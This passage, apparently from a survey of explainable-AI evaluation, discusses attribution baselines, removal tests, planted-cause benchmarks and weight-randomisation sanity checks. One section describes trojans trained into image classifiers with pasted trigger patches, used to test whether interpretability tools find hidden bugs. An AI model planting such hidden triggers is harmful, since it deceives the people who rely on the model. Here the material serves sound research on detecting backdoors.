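An average is a less extreme choice. Suppose the training data consist of two inputs, $(0,0)$ and $(4,2)$, so the mean is $(2,1)$. A developer can use this mean as the baseline. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, instead starts from many training inputs in turn and averages the resulting attributions:

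$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\right]$$

Here $D$ is the training data. The same prediction then has at least four attributions:

| Explanation baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, (0, 0) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean of the data, (2, 1) | −4 | 3 | −1 |
| Each training input in turn, results averaged | −5 | 2 | −3 |

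$x_1=1$ is below the mean, so its score becomes negative. The last two rows differ because the output at the average input is 6, whereas the average of the two outputs is 8.

For photographs, the mean of a large dataset is a blur that resembles none of them. A sampled baseline is a real photograph, but it usually shows something unrelated, so the images on the path to the input look like double exposures. A blurred copy of the input keeps its colours and large shapes. It works as a comparison for fine detail, but a patch of clear sky hardly changes when blurred and so scores near zero. Random noise seldom matches the input, but it looks nothing like the photographs the network was trained on.

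A counterfactual baseline is a realistic version of the same input without what the model detected, such as the same chest X-ray with a healthy lung. Producing one requires a generative model, and any of the generative model's mistakes end up in the attribution.

### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

For the Shapley value, the baseline question is how to define $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are present. With data available, there are two common answers:

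$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X'_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Marginal replacement copies values for the missing features $\bar S$ from a random training example without regard to the remaining features, so it might give a 19-year-old loan applicant 30 years of employment. Conditional replacement draws only values that fit the remaining features, which requires a model of how the features depend on one another.

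The difference matters when features are correlated. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ always be equal, each being 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Compare the models $f=x_1$ and $g=x_1+10x_1(1-x_2)$, which have the same output on every input that can occur. At $(1,1)$ the Shapley values are:

| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $f=x_1$ | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $g=x_1+10x_1(1-x_2)$ | (3, −2.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

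Conditional values split the credit equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, even though $f$ never uses $x_2$, because knowing $x_2$ is as good as knowing $x_1$. They are also the same for $f$ and $g$. Marginal values differ between the two models, but the large scores for $g$ come from its output of 11 at $(1,0)$, an input that never occurs. An engineer checking what a program does with each field would want the marginal values, while someone asking what each field reveals about the prediction would want the conditional ones.

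*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) reviews these options and a third, which replaces removed features using the causal relations among the features, so those relations must be known. Lu's example of the contrast, $f=x_1+x_2$ with the same correlated pair, doesn't show a difference, because both conventions give the same scores at the two inputs that can occur.

The more useful evidence in Lu's paper comes from text, where a classifier labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To measure the effect of "plot" when "confusing" is also missing, conditional replacement used a language model to fill both gaps, and one result was "practice is fun but brief". The classifier gave this a 51% probability of being negative, but gave "plot is fun but brief" only 3%. "Plot" therefore appears to count strongly against a negative label, but much of the difference is due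 to "practice", because a replacement that fits its context can still affect the prediction.

Lu therefore gives more weight to uninformative replacements, using the entropy of the classifier's prediction for the replacement alone. The weighted versions scored better than the unweighted ones on five text datasets. However, the weights multiply the output after removal and are not rescaled to average one, so a word can receive a positive score even when its replacement is the same word. The scores therefore lose completeness. The tests could not detect this because they used only the ranking of the words. On three of the datasets, marginal replacement did better than conditional replacement, even though it produces odd sentences.

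### Eleven ways to fill the gaps in a test

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the results of deletion and insertion depend on the evaluation baseline. Picard and colleagues used more than 15 attribution methods to explain predictions of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and compared the methods' rankings under 11 baselines. The comparison covered 14,000 explanations.

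Four of the baselines were single colours: zero, the dataset mean, the dataset median, and a random colour. Two were noise, drawn from a uniform or a normal distribution. Three used the image itself, by filling the gap with its average colour, shuffling pixels across the whole image, or shuffling them within a small area. The last two scrambled either the amplitude or the phase of the image's frequency components.

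The ranking of the attribution methods changed considerably with the baseline under deletion, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable baseline. The ranking stayed much the same under insertion, which at first makes insertion seem the better test.

Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. They measured how far the network's internal representation of each partly filled image was from that of the nearest training image, treating distant images as unusual. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filling, so the best score goes to the map that makes the image recognizable in the fewest steps, and this may be largely the same map whatever the filling. The distance has no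 natural cut-off between normal and unusual, so the contrast between the two tests is more informative than the exact percentages.

The pattern was weaker on a vision transformer, a different kind of image network. With nine baselines and 6,000 explanations, deletion was as unstable as before, and insertion became slightly unstable too. Combining the tests did not solve the problem. Symmetric Relevance Gain, an earlier proposal, subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, and its developers had found it more stable. When Picard and colleagues tested it with 10 baselines and 12 attribution methods, the ranking still depended on the baseline. They suspect that the earlier trials included only baselines that left much of the information in place.

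### Why the winner changes, in a linear model

The instability occurs even in a linear model. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+x_2$, which outputs 8 at $(1,5)$. The gradient is (3, 1), so it ranks $x_1$ first. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (3, 5), which ranks $x_2$ first. The table shows the output before removal and after each step, and a faster fall counts as better.

| What removal does | $x_2$ first (gradient × input) | $x_1$ first (gradient) | Better order |
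|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the feature to 0 | 8, 3, 0 | 8, 5, 0 | Gradient × input |
| Subtracts 1 | 8, 7, 4 | 8, 5, 4 | Gradient |
| Adds noise with mean ½ | 8, 8.5, 10 | 8, 9.5, 10 | Gradient × input |
| Replaces the feature with noise of mean ½ | 8, 3.5, 2 | 8, 6.5, 2 | Gradient × input |

For noise, the entries are average outputs. There is a general rule behind the table. If a linear model has weights $w_i$ and the test replaces $x_i$ with $r_i$, the outputs after each of the $d$ removals sum to

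$$d\,f(x)-\sum_{k=1}^{d}(d-k+1)\,w_{u_k}\big(x_{u_k}-r_{u_k}\big)$$

where $u_k$ is the feature removed at step $k$. Early removals have the largest multipliers, so the best order starts with the largest $w_i(x_i-r_i)$. This is exactly the integrated-gradients score with $r$ as the explanation baseline. In a linear model, then, an attribution whose baseline matches the filling always gets the best possible deletion score. An attribution with a different baseline may lose even though its arithmetic is right.

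Picard and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best order when removed features are replaced with zero. They also state that the plain gradient is best when removal adds uniform noise between 0 and 1. As printed, this proposition has the wrong sign, because adding positive noise raises the output most for the features with the largest weights, so deletion is lowest when those features come last. The proposition holds if the test subtracts the noise instead. It also doesn't match the uniform-noise baseline in their experiments, which replaced pixels with noise rather than adding noise to them. Their broader conclusion that the best attribution for one kind of removal need not be the best for another still holds, as the first two rows of the table show.

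### Erasing information without making strange images

Picard and colleagues propose that a baseline should remove the information the network uses while keeping the image close to the training distribution. They measured the first property by how far the network's class scores fell, and the second by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the standard baselines did well on both measures. Those that removed more information also produced images further from the training data.

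Many of the fillings were not neutral either. When given an image made entirely of filling, the network often predicted some class with high confidence. A plain or noisy image that looks empty to a person can be evidence for a class to a network, so replacing pixels with filling can add information as well as remove it.

A generative model can fill the gap with a realistic background, but this fails in a different way. Picard and colleagues discuss a well-known classifier that tells huskies from wolves by whether there is snow in the picture. A correct attribution highlights the snow. When the test removes it, the generative model uses the rest of the scene to fill the gap with more snow, so the prediction hardly changes and the correct attribution looks wrong. In another example, a random mask and a structured one led to reconstructions with much the same content and identical deletion scores.

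They conclude that the filling should not depend on the image, but should depend on the network, because networks differ in what they treat as uninformative. Their own baseline is a picture that produces no activity in the network's next-to-last layer. Let $h$ be the network up to that layer. A picture can be split into waves, each with a strength and an alignment, or phase. Their method fixes the strengths $r$ at the dataset's average, which keeps the result somewhat like a photograph, and searches for the phases $\theta$ that bring $h$ closest to zero:

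$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\big\|h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\theta})\big)\big\|_2^2,\qquad x^*=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\theta^*})$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequency components back into pixels. If $h$ reaches zero, only the constant terms of the last layer contribute to the class scores. Picard and colleagues produced such pictures for nine networks, and the pictures looked very different from one another.

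When the altered images were equally strange, the new baseline erased more information than the standard ones. The comparison somewhat favours the new baseline, because the search for it suppresses the activity that produces the class scores used to measure removal. The search may also miss the best baseline, and pasting part of a baseline into a photograph still leaves an artificial boundary. More importantly, nobody knew the correct ranking of the attribution methods, so the experiment could not show that the new baseline gives the right one. Retraining on damaged images avoids the trade-off between removing information and making images strange, but it tests a different network from the original.

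### A healthy version of the same patient

In medical data, a low value can be a sign of disease. Manometry records pressure along the oesophagus during swallowing, and in some diseases the normal wave of pressure is missing. A zero baseline nearly matches the readings where the wave should be, so those readings get attribution scores close to zero even if the classifier relies on them.

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard. The baseline should give almost no evidence for the disease, look like a real scan, and stay close to the patient's own. They generated such baselines in two ways. In the first, they used an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and adjusted the code until the classifier classified the rebuilt scan as healthy. In the second, they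 used a diffusion model to add noise to the scan and then remove it while steering the result towards the healthy class, without using the classifier.

They then computed integrated gradients on three kinds of medical data and measured the percentage of attribution that fell outside the region annotated as diseased. Lower is better.

| Explanation baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
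| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Ones | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 50 training samples, averaged | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Counterfactual (diffusion) | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Counterfactual (autoencoder) | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The counterfactuals did best overall, although a simple blur was about as good on chest X-rays. Scans of other healthy people worked less well as baselines. With one random healthy scan, 83% of the attribution fell outside the marked region for manometry, 94% for X-rays and 75% for MRI. Even with the best baseline, most of the attribution fell outside the marked region on all three datasets.

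Geiger and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that if a perfect counterfactual differs from the scan only in the diseased pixels, all other pixels score zero, because $x_i-x'_i$ is zero for them. They prove that for a less perfect baseline, the worst-case error grows in proportion to its distance from the perfect one. They tested this by adding tumour-like shapes to healthy brain scans, so that the original scan was the exact counterfactual. The attributions gradually got worse as the baseline moved away from the original scan.

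If a classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, and the generative model leaves that label unchanged, the label gets a score of zero by construction. The attribution then hides the classifier's reliance on it, which a developer needs to know about. Checking the attribution's overlap with annotated regions would not reveal the problem, because overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

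Geiger and colleagues ran removal tests with three fillings, and the results depended on the filling. As a check, they took the zero-baseline attribution and erased everything outside the annotated region. If the tests measured attention to the disease, this map should have done well, but it did not do well on any dataset. Either the classifier used information from elsewhere in the image or the fillings disturbed it. They could not tell which, so they did not use the removal tests to judge the baselines.

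### When zero is physically impossible

Engineers use neural networks as fast substitutes for simulations of heat, air and water. Setting a temperature field to zero can mean no heat, but in a simulation of water flowing through rock, setting the permeability of part of the rock to zero stops water from flowing through that part.

The choice of baseline can determine whether an attribution identifies a bottleneck. If water has to pass through two layers of equal thickness with permeabilities $a_1$ and $a_2$, their combined permeability is $f(a_1,a_2)=2a_1a_2/(a_1+a_2)$, which is 3 for $a=(6,2)$. With zero as the baseline, setting either permeability to zero stops the flow, so the Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5). They would be equal for any two permeabilities, so they can't identify the bottleneck. With the average permeability of 4 as the baseline, the Shapley values are about (0.57, −1.57),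 and the negative value shows that the less permeable layer holds the water back.

In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate Shapley values for such simulations and examine the choice of baseline. They recommend a mean where zero is physically inadmissible, as with permeability or density, and near boundaries where zero would violate the conditions of the problem. For fluid flowing round a cylinder, for example, they used the mean of the training data. Elsewhere they mostly used zero because it is the easiest to interpret. They also used zero for their main results on flow through rock.

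In their comparison of zero with each sample's own mean, they studied flow through rock and a chemical spreading through a porous material. They tested how well the summed scores predicted the output when random sets of cells kept their values and the rest were set to the baseline. This faithfulness score hardly changed with the baseline, yet the two maps they show for one rock sample differ greatly. The test uses the same baseline as the attribution, so it measures how faithful a map is relative to that baseline and cannot help an engineer choose which baseline to use.

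### Choosing a prediction instead of an input

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a baseline prediction instead of a baseline image. For a classifier with $C$ classes, this baseline gives every class the probability $1/C$. The method changes the image in small steps until its prediction approaches the baseline, and adds up the gradients along the way.

The method aims to move the predictions along the shortest route under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. The square roots of the probabilities lie on a sphere, and the shortest route is an arc between the two points. With two classes, the halfway point between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.72, 0.28), while the plain average is (0.70, 0.30). At each step, the method searches for a change to the image that moves the prediction towards the next point on the arc. It limits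 the size of the change and penalizes speckled patterns, because changes that people can barely see often have a large effect on a network's output.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other attribution methods on six ImageNet networks. Blur integrated gradients, one of the ten, follows a path of increasingly blurred copies of the image. Magnitude-aligned scores measure whether the total attribution of the features restored or removed so far tracks the change in confidence, so they depend on the size of the attributions as well as their order.

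| Network | Test | Integrated gradients | Blur integrated gradients | FRInGe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Magnitude-aligned insertion (higher is better) | 0.443 | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.415 | 0.563 | 0.492 |
| | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.130 |
| Inception-v3 | Magnitude-aligned insertion (higher is better) | 0.673 | 0.735 | 0.761 |
| | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.709 |
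| | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.271 | 0.174 | 0.240 |

FRInGe had the highest average magnitude-aligned insertion score on five of the six networks. Blur integrated gradients did best on ordinary insertion and deletion. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that this may be because the tests also used blur to replace removed features. In the linear model, too, a method does best when its baseline matches the test's filling.

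FRInGe moves the baseline problem more than it solves it, because the image at the end of the path still serves as the baseline for the scores. The model's prediction for that image may fall short of the uniform reference, and the image depends on the step limits and the speckle penalty, without which the results were worse. A uniform prediction can also come from an image with conflicting evidence rather than one with no evidence. However, the reference is easy to change. A tie between two classes, for instance, would let a user ask what separates them.

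### A defect, or a different question?

Picard and colleagues treat dependence on the baseline as a defect of the metrics, and Martino and Tschiatschek list it among the weaknesses of integrated gradients. Stiller and colleagues take the opposite view of attributions. They argue that changing the baseline changes the question, so the maps need not agree, and authors should report the baseline along with the map. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, make a similar point about Shapley values for graphs such as molecules. They treat the baseline, and the choice between removing an atom's features and removing the atom itself, as modelling decisions that define what the Shapley values divide up.

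For explanation baselines, the second view is more convincing. The four attributions at the start all follow correctly from their baselines, and a doctor who wants to know how a scan differs from a healthy one has good reason to reject a black image. A rejected loan applicant may want a comparison with approved applicants. But this defence works only if someone can say what the comparison is and why a reader would care. Few people looking at a heat map want to know how the photograph differs from random noise. The defence also doesn't cover a developer who tries several baselines and publishes the most attractive map, because that choice isn't based on what readers want to know.

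The defence is weaker for evaluation baselines. Researchers use deletion to decide which attribution method is more faithful, but a ranking that reverses when the baseline changes from black to grey does not support a general conclusion about faithfulness. Part of the reversal may arise because the methods and the test use different baselines, as in the linear model. Researchers can remove that part by using the same baseline for both, but the experiment on flow through rock shows that they cannot use a matched test to choose the baseline.

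The proposed criteria also conflict. Picard and colleagues want a filling that is independent of the image, so it cannot put back what the test removed, while Geiger and colleagues want a baseline as close to the image as possible, so only the disease differs. Each requirement suits its purpose, but together they rule out using the same baseline for the explanation and the test.

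## Tests with a known answer and tests on untrained networks

Picard and colleagues could not tell which evaluation baseline ranked attribution methods correctly, because nobody knew the correct ranking. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the cause of a prediction, such as a coloured patch that a network learns to associate with one class, and checking whether the attribution highlights it. Another test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what the network has learned. If the attribution stays the same, it probably depended little on what the network had learned.

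### Planting the cause in the data

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heat maps for image classifiers, describes a dataset of circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The classifier must name the shape. Unlike the leaf in the earlier butterfly example, the scene carries no information about the label, so a heat map that highlights it is in error. Some of the shapes are very small, which makes the test hard for methods that produce coarse heat maps.

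This assumption is reasonable but not guaranteed to hold, since a round hat in the scene could still raise the score for "circle". High accuracy also doesn't show which part of the planted shape the network uses. Suppose the experimenter sets two neighbouring pixels to $x_1=x_2=1$ in one class and to 0 otherwise. The models $f=x_1$, $g=x_2$ and $h=(x_1+x_2)/2$ all classify every example correctly. The planted answer gives both pixels equal credit, which is right for $h$. For $f$ the correct attribution is (1, 0), but the benchmark would give that attribution a lower score because it misses half the shape.

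Tables of data have the same problem. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 20 features, of which five or six determine the label and the rest are noise. When the rule is linear, with weight $W_{c,j}$ for feature $j$ and class $c$, the true share of an informative feature is

$$\frac{|W_{c,j}(x_j-\bar x_j)|}{\sum_{l}|W_{c,l}(x_l-\bar x_l)|}$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's mean and the sum runs over the informative features. This formula describes the rule that produced the labels, whereas the attribution methods explain a network trained on those labels. The network classified about 921 of 1,000 test examples correctly under the linear rule and about 840 under a rule with interactions. The benchmark scores only these examples, but a network can be right without weighing the features as the formula does.

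*XAI-Units* (2025) makes this objection to several earlier benchmarks and pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models, whose workings the experimenter knows exactly. However, a handcrafted model may be much tidier than a trained one, in which several parts often do the same job.

### Measuring the answer on the trained network

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, keep the trained network and measure the answer on it. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and tails, where the combination of parts determines the class. The true importance of a part is the fall in the network's output when that part is missing:

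$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

Here $S_j$ is the set of pixels that make up the part. The training data include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is in-distribution. Because the answer comes from the network, it is still valid when the network makes mistakes.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes, about 47,000 in 47 classes, and trained a ResNet50 on them. They also built a table with three features, each restricted to steps of 0.01 between 0 and 1, and trained a small network to predict whether

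$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big)+0.25\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big)+0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big)>0.6$$

For the table, the true importance of a feature is how much the output falls when that feature drops by one step. The outlines of the birds were also turned into time series. In the results below, overlap measures how closely the attribution matches the true distribution of importance, with 1 for a perfect match. AUC measures how well the attribution separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, and a random map scores about 0.5. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, KernelSHAP belongs to the SHAP family, and LORE is based on rules.

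| Method | Silhouettes, overlap | Silhouettes, AUC | Table, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

On the silhouettes, LIME ranks last by overlap and first by AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions from a segmentation program, which separates the bird from the background. This separation produces a high AUC even if the method assigns importance to the wrong part of the bird. The differences in overlap between methods are small compared with the variation between images, so they are weak evidence of which method is best.

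The gradient's near-perfect score on the table follows almost directly from the definition of the answer. Lowering a feature by 0.01 and recording the change is a standard way to approximate a gradient. To see how much this matters, treat the weighted sum itself as the model and take the input $(1,\,0.5,\,0.5)$:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the sum | 0.500 | 0.177 | 0.088 |
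| Share of the sum | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| Fall after one step down | 0.00006 | 0.00280 | 0.00140 |
| Share of the falls | 1% | 66% | 33% |

With a baseline of zero, occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give the shares in the second row. The benchmark would mark these shares wrong, because a small step from $x_1=1$, where the sine curve is flat, changes almost nothing. Both rows are correct, but they measure different things. *AGOP-IxG* has a similar bias, because its reference answer for nonlinear rules is itself a gradient multiplied by the input.

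The silhouettes have a milder version of the problem. Removing one part at a time is occlusion, so if a network can recognize a bird from either its beak or its tail, both parts get a true importance of zero, as in the earlier example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$.

### Sixteen methods look for a trojan

A trojan is a hidden association that someone trains into a network so that a particular trigger in the input produces an output they chose. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used trojans to test whether interpretability tools help people find bugs. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet after pasting small image patches into some of the photographs and changing those photographs' labels. A smiley emoji made the network output "bullfrog", and a clownfish made it output "albatross". Each patch measured 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224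 photograph, and one photograph in 3,000 contained a given patch.

The four patches worked on 92% to 98% of the test images. This is much better evidence that the network uses the planted feature than high accuracy would be, because adding the patch changes the prediction. It still doesn't show which pixels of the patch the network relies on.

Casper and colleagues then tested 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs containing patches, and repeated the test on a second network, VGG19. They measured the correlation between each attribution map and a mask with ones on the patch and zeros elsewhere. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector, which they used as a control explanation. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average: the plain gradient, LIME, sampled Shapley values and two other methods that alter the input. The remaining ten, including integrated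 gradients, did not. Occlusion may have had an advantage because it covers the image with blocks, and the trigger was a block.

An earlier analysis by the same team measured the average absolute difference between map and mask, and added a blank map of zeros as a second control. Most methods usually had a lower error than the edge detector, but all except occlusion almost always had a higher error than the blank map. The blank map's error is only 0.082 because the patch covers just 8.2% of the photograph. A map with 1 on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else has a higher error, 0.092, even though it marks the patch perfectly and its correlation with the mask is exactly 1. The weak correlations in the final version are therefore better evidence against the methods than the comparison with the blank map.

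It is uncertain how far the result applies to ordinary bugs. The same network also had trojans triggered by real objects already in the photographs, such as a fork that should make it answer "cicada". Casper and colleagues consider these perhaps the most realistic kind, but these trojans worked on only 31% to 43% of images and were left out of the comparison of attribution methods. A method that finds a strong, compact cause such as a pasted emoji could miss a weak, diffuse one, such as a hospital scanner's slight effect on the contrast of an X-ray.

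*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) blends the trigger into the image like a watermark, so that it is less conspicuous and the altered images stay close to the original data. Since the experimenter has the clean image, they can restore the original pixels under the trigger without having to choose an evaluation baseline.

### Randomising the weights

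Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues noticed that some attribution maps looked much like the output of an edge detector (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). They replaced the weights of the ImageNet network Inception v3 with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They also randomised single layers and ran the tests on smaller networks.

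In a companion test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps can't explain the relation between images and labels.

The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the weights did, but the maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed. This agrees with a proof, cited in the survey by Deng and colleagues, that guided backpropagation recovers the input image instead of reflecting the network's decision.

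For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the test result depended on how the scores were compared. After several blocks of layers had been given random weights, people could still see the bird in the attribution maps, and the absolute scores still had a high rank correlation with those from the trained network. When the scores were compared with their signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

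A linear model with four pixels shows how this happens. Let the input be $(0,0,1,1)$ and the last two weights be 2 and −1. Gradient times input gives $(0,0,2,-1)$. If randomisation changes those weights to 1 and 1, the map becomes $(0,0,1,1)$. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0 with signs included and 0.94 after taking absolute values. Black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of the object remains in any map that multiplies by the input.

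### How noise can pass and a faithful map can fail

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined another common measure, the structural similarity index. For two maps $A$ and $B$, it contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. A low value counts as a pass. If a "method" ignores the network and draws fresh random scores each time, the expected covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, so it passes almost perfectly. Noisy methods such as the plain gradient get some of the same benefit.

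Starting at the output layer also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomizing the layers above them can't make the network respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues calculated the probability that weak signals exceed strong ones when a neuron combines them with random weights. For two equally large groups of signals, one ten times as strong as the other, this probability is about 3%, given that the strong group's contribution is positive.

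In some networks, randomising a layer barely affects the output. ResNet-34, for example, has skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one of its late layers, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful explanation should then change very little, so it would do badly on a test that rewards large changes.

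Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, and guided backpropagation did better on this removal test than the gradient and integrated gradients. They take this as a sign that randomisation tests are a poor way to rank methods. The result is only weak evidence for guided backpropagation, however, because removal tests are also flawed. Covering the edges of an object may lower the output whether or not the map that found the edges depended on the network. Their more modest recommendation is easier to accept. They suggest using randomisation to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, without treating a bigger response as a better explanation.

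Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that the choice of images also affects the test's result. In a photograph with one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object, since there is little else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld therefore made images containing a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and differed visibly from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

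Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it doesn't need a layer order or a measure of similarity between maps. Hedström et al. found both more reliable than the original. But a map that becomes more complex after randomisation may still have highlighted the wrong features before it.

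The original test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier and reports that the maps are more similar when measured by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition for any explanation method. That is right only if the randomisation changes which features the network responds to, and the skip connections show that it doesn't always do so. Passing the test is also not sufficient, because a method that multiplied every gradient by −1 would produce maps that depend on the weights just as much as the original ones, but with every sign wrong.

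### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many locations in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. Many methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

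The paper's experiments use probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the input from a network's internal activity. Probes on BERT, a language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than random guessing at every layer. But they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For predicting parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Layers with random weights preserve much of the information in the input words, so probes can use it there too.

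The proposed remedy is to test each finding against explicit alternatives. Let $T$ measure how well an explanation fits the trained network, and let $T_1,\dots,T_B$ be the results of the same procedure on $B$ random networks. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

For an attribution, $T$ could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of changing the features. If the trained network gets 0.6 and four of 100 random networks do at least as well, then $\hat p=5/101$, or about 0.05. Even 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, so the test need not cost much. (Intervals for the scores themselves are a separate matter.)

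For attribution, the argument relies on earlier work, chiefly by Adebayo and colleagues, so the objections to their test apply here too. Some of those objections are easier to answer for this version of the test. Fresh noise would pass a test that only requires the map to change, but it would not correlate with the effects of real interventions. However, this version requires carrying out those interventions, which raises the problem of what to replace a removed feature with.

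*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. It also raises the deeper problem that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Suppose a network copies its input to two internal units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is on. An explanation based only on $A$ reproduces every output, and so does one based only on $B$. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between them, but switching on each unit independently would show that both matter.

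The alternative therefore has to match the claim. Beating networks with random weights supports the claim that an explanation depends on something the network learned. A developer who believes a map shows that a classifier relies on the lung rather than the hospital's label in the corner needs a harder comparison, such as a second network trained to recognize the hospital. Yona and Greenfeld's shape and digit networks provide this kind of comparison. Because the experimenters planted both objects, they also know which object each map should highlight.

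## Experiments that compare the metrics with one another

Researchers can test a metric as they would any measuring instrument. They can repeat the measurement under slightly different conditions, check whether a real explanation scores better than a control explanation, and compare the result with other metrics of the same property. These tests don't require the true scores, but they can't prove that a metric measures the right thing, because consistent results can still be wrong.

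### Every photograph as an examiner

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. They treated each photograph as an examiner who uses the metric to rank the attribution methods. If the metric is reliable, the examiners should largely agree. Krippendorff's alpha measures this:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

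Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The experiment used four attribution methods, an edge detector as a control, and one network, which classified 86% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. One metric removed 100 pixels in order of score and averaged the fall in the network's output across the removal steps. Another correlated the scores of 100 randomly chosen pixels with the fall in output when each was removed alone.

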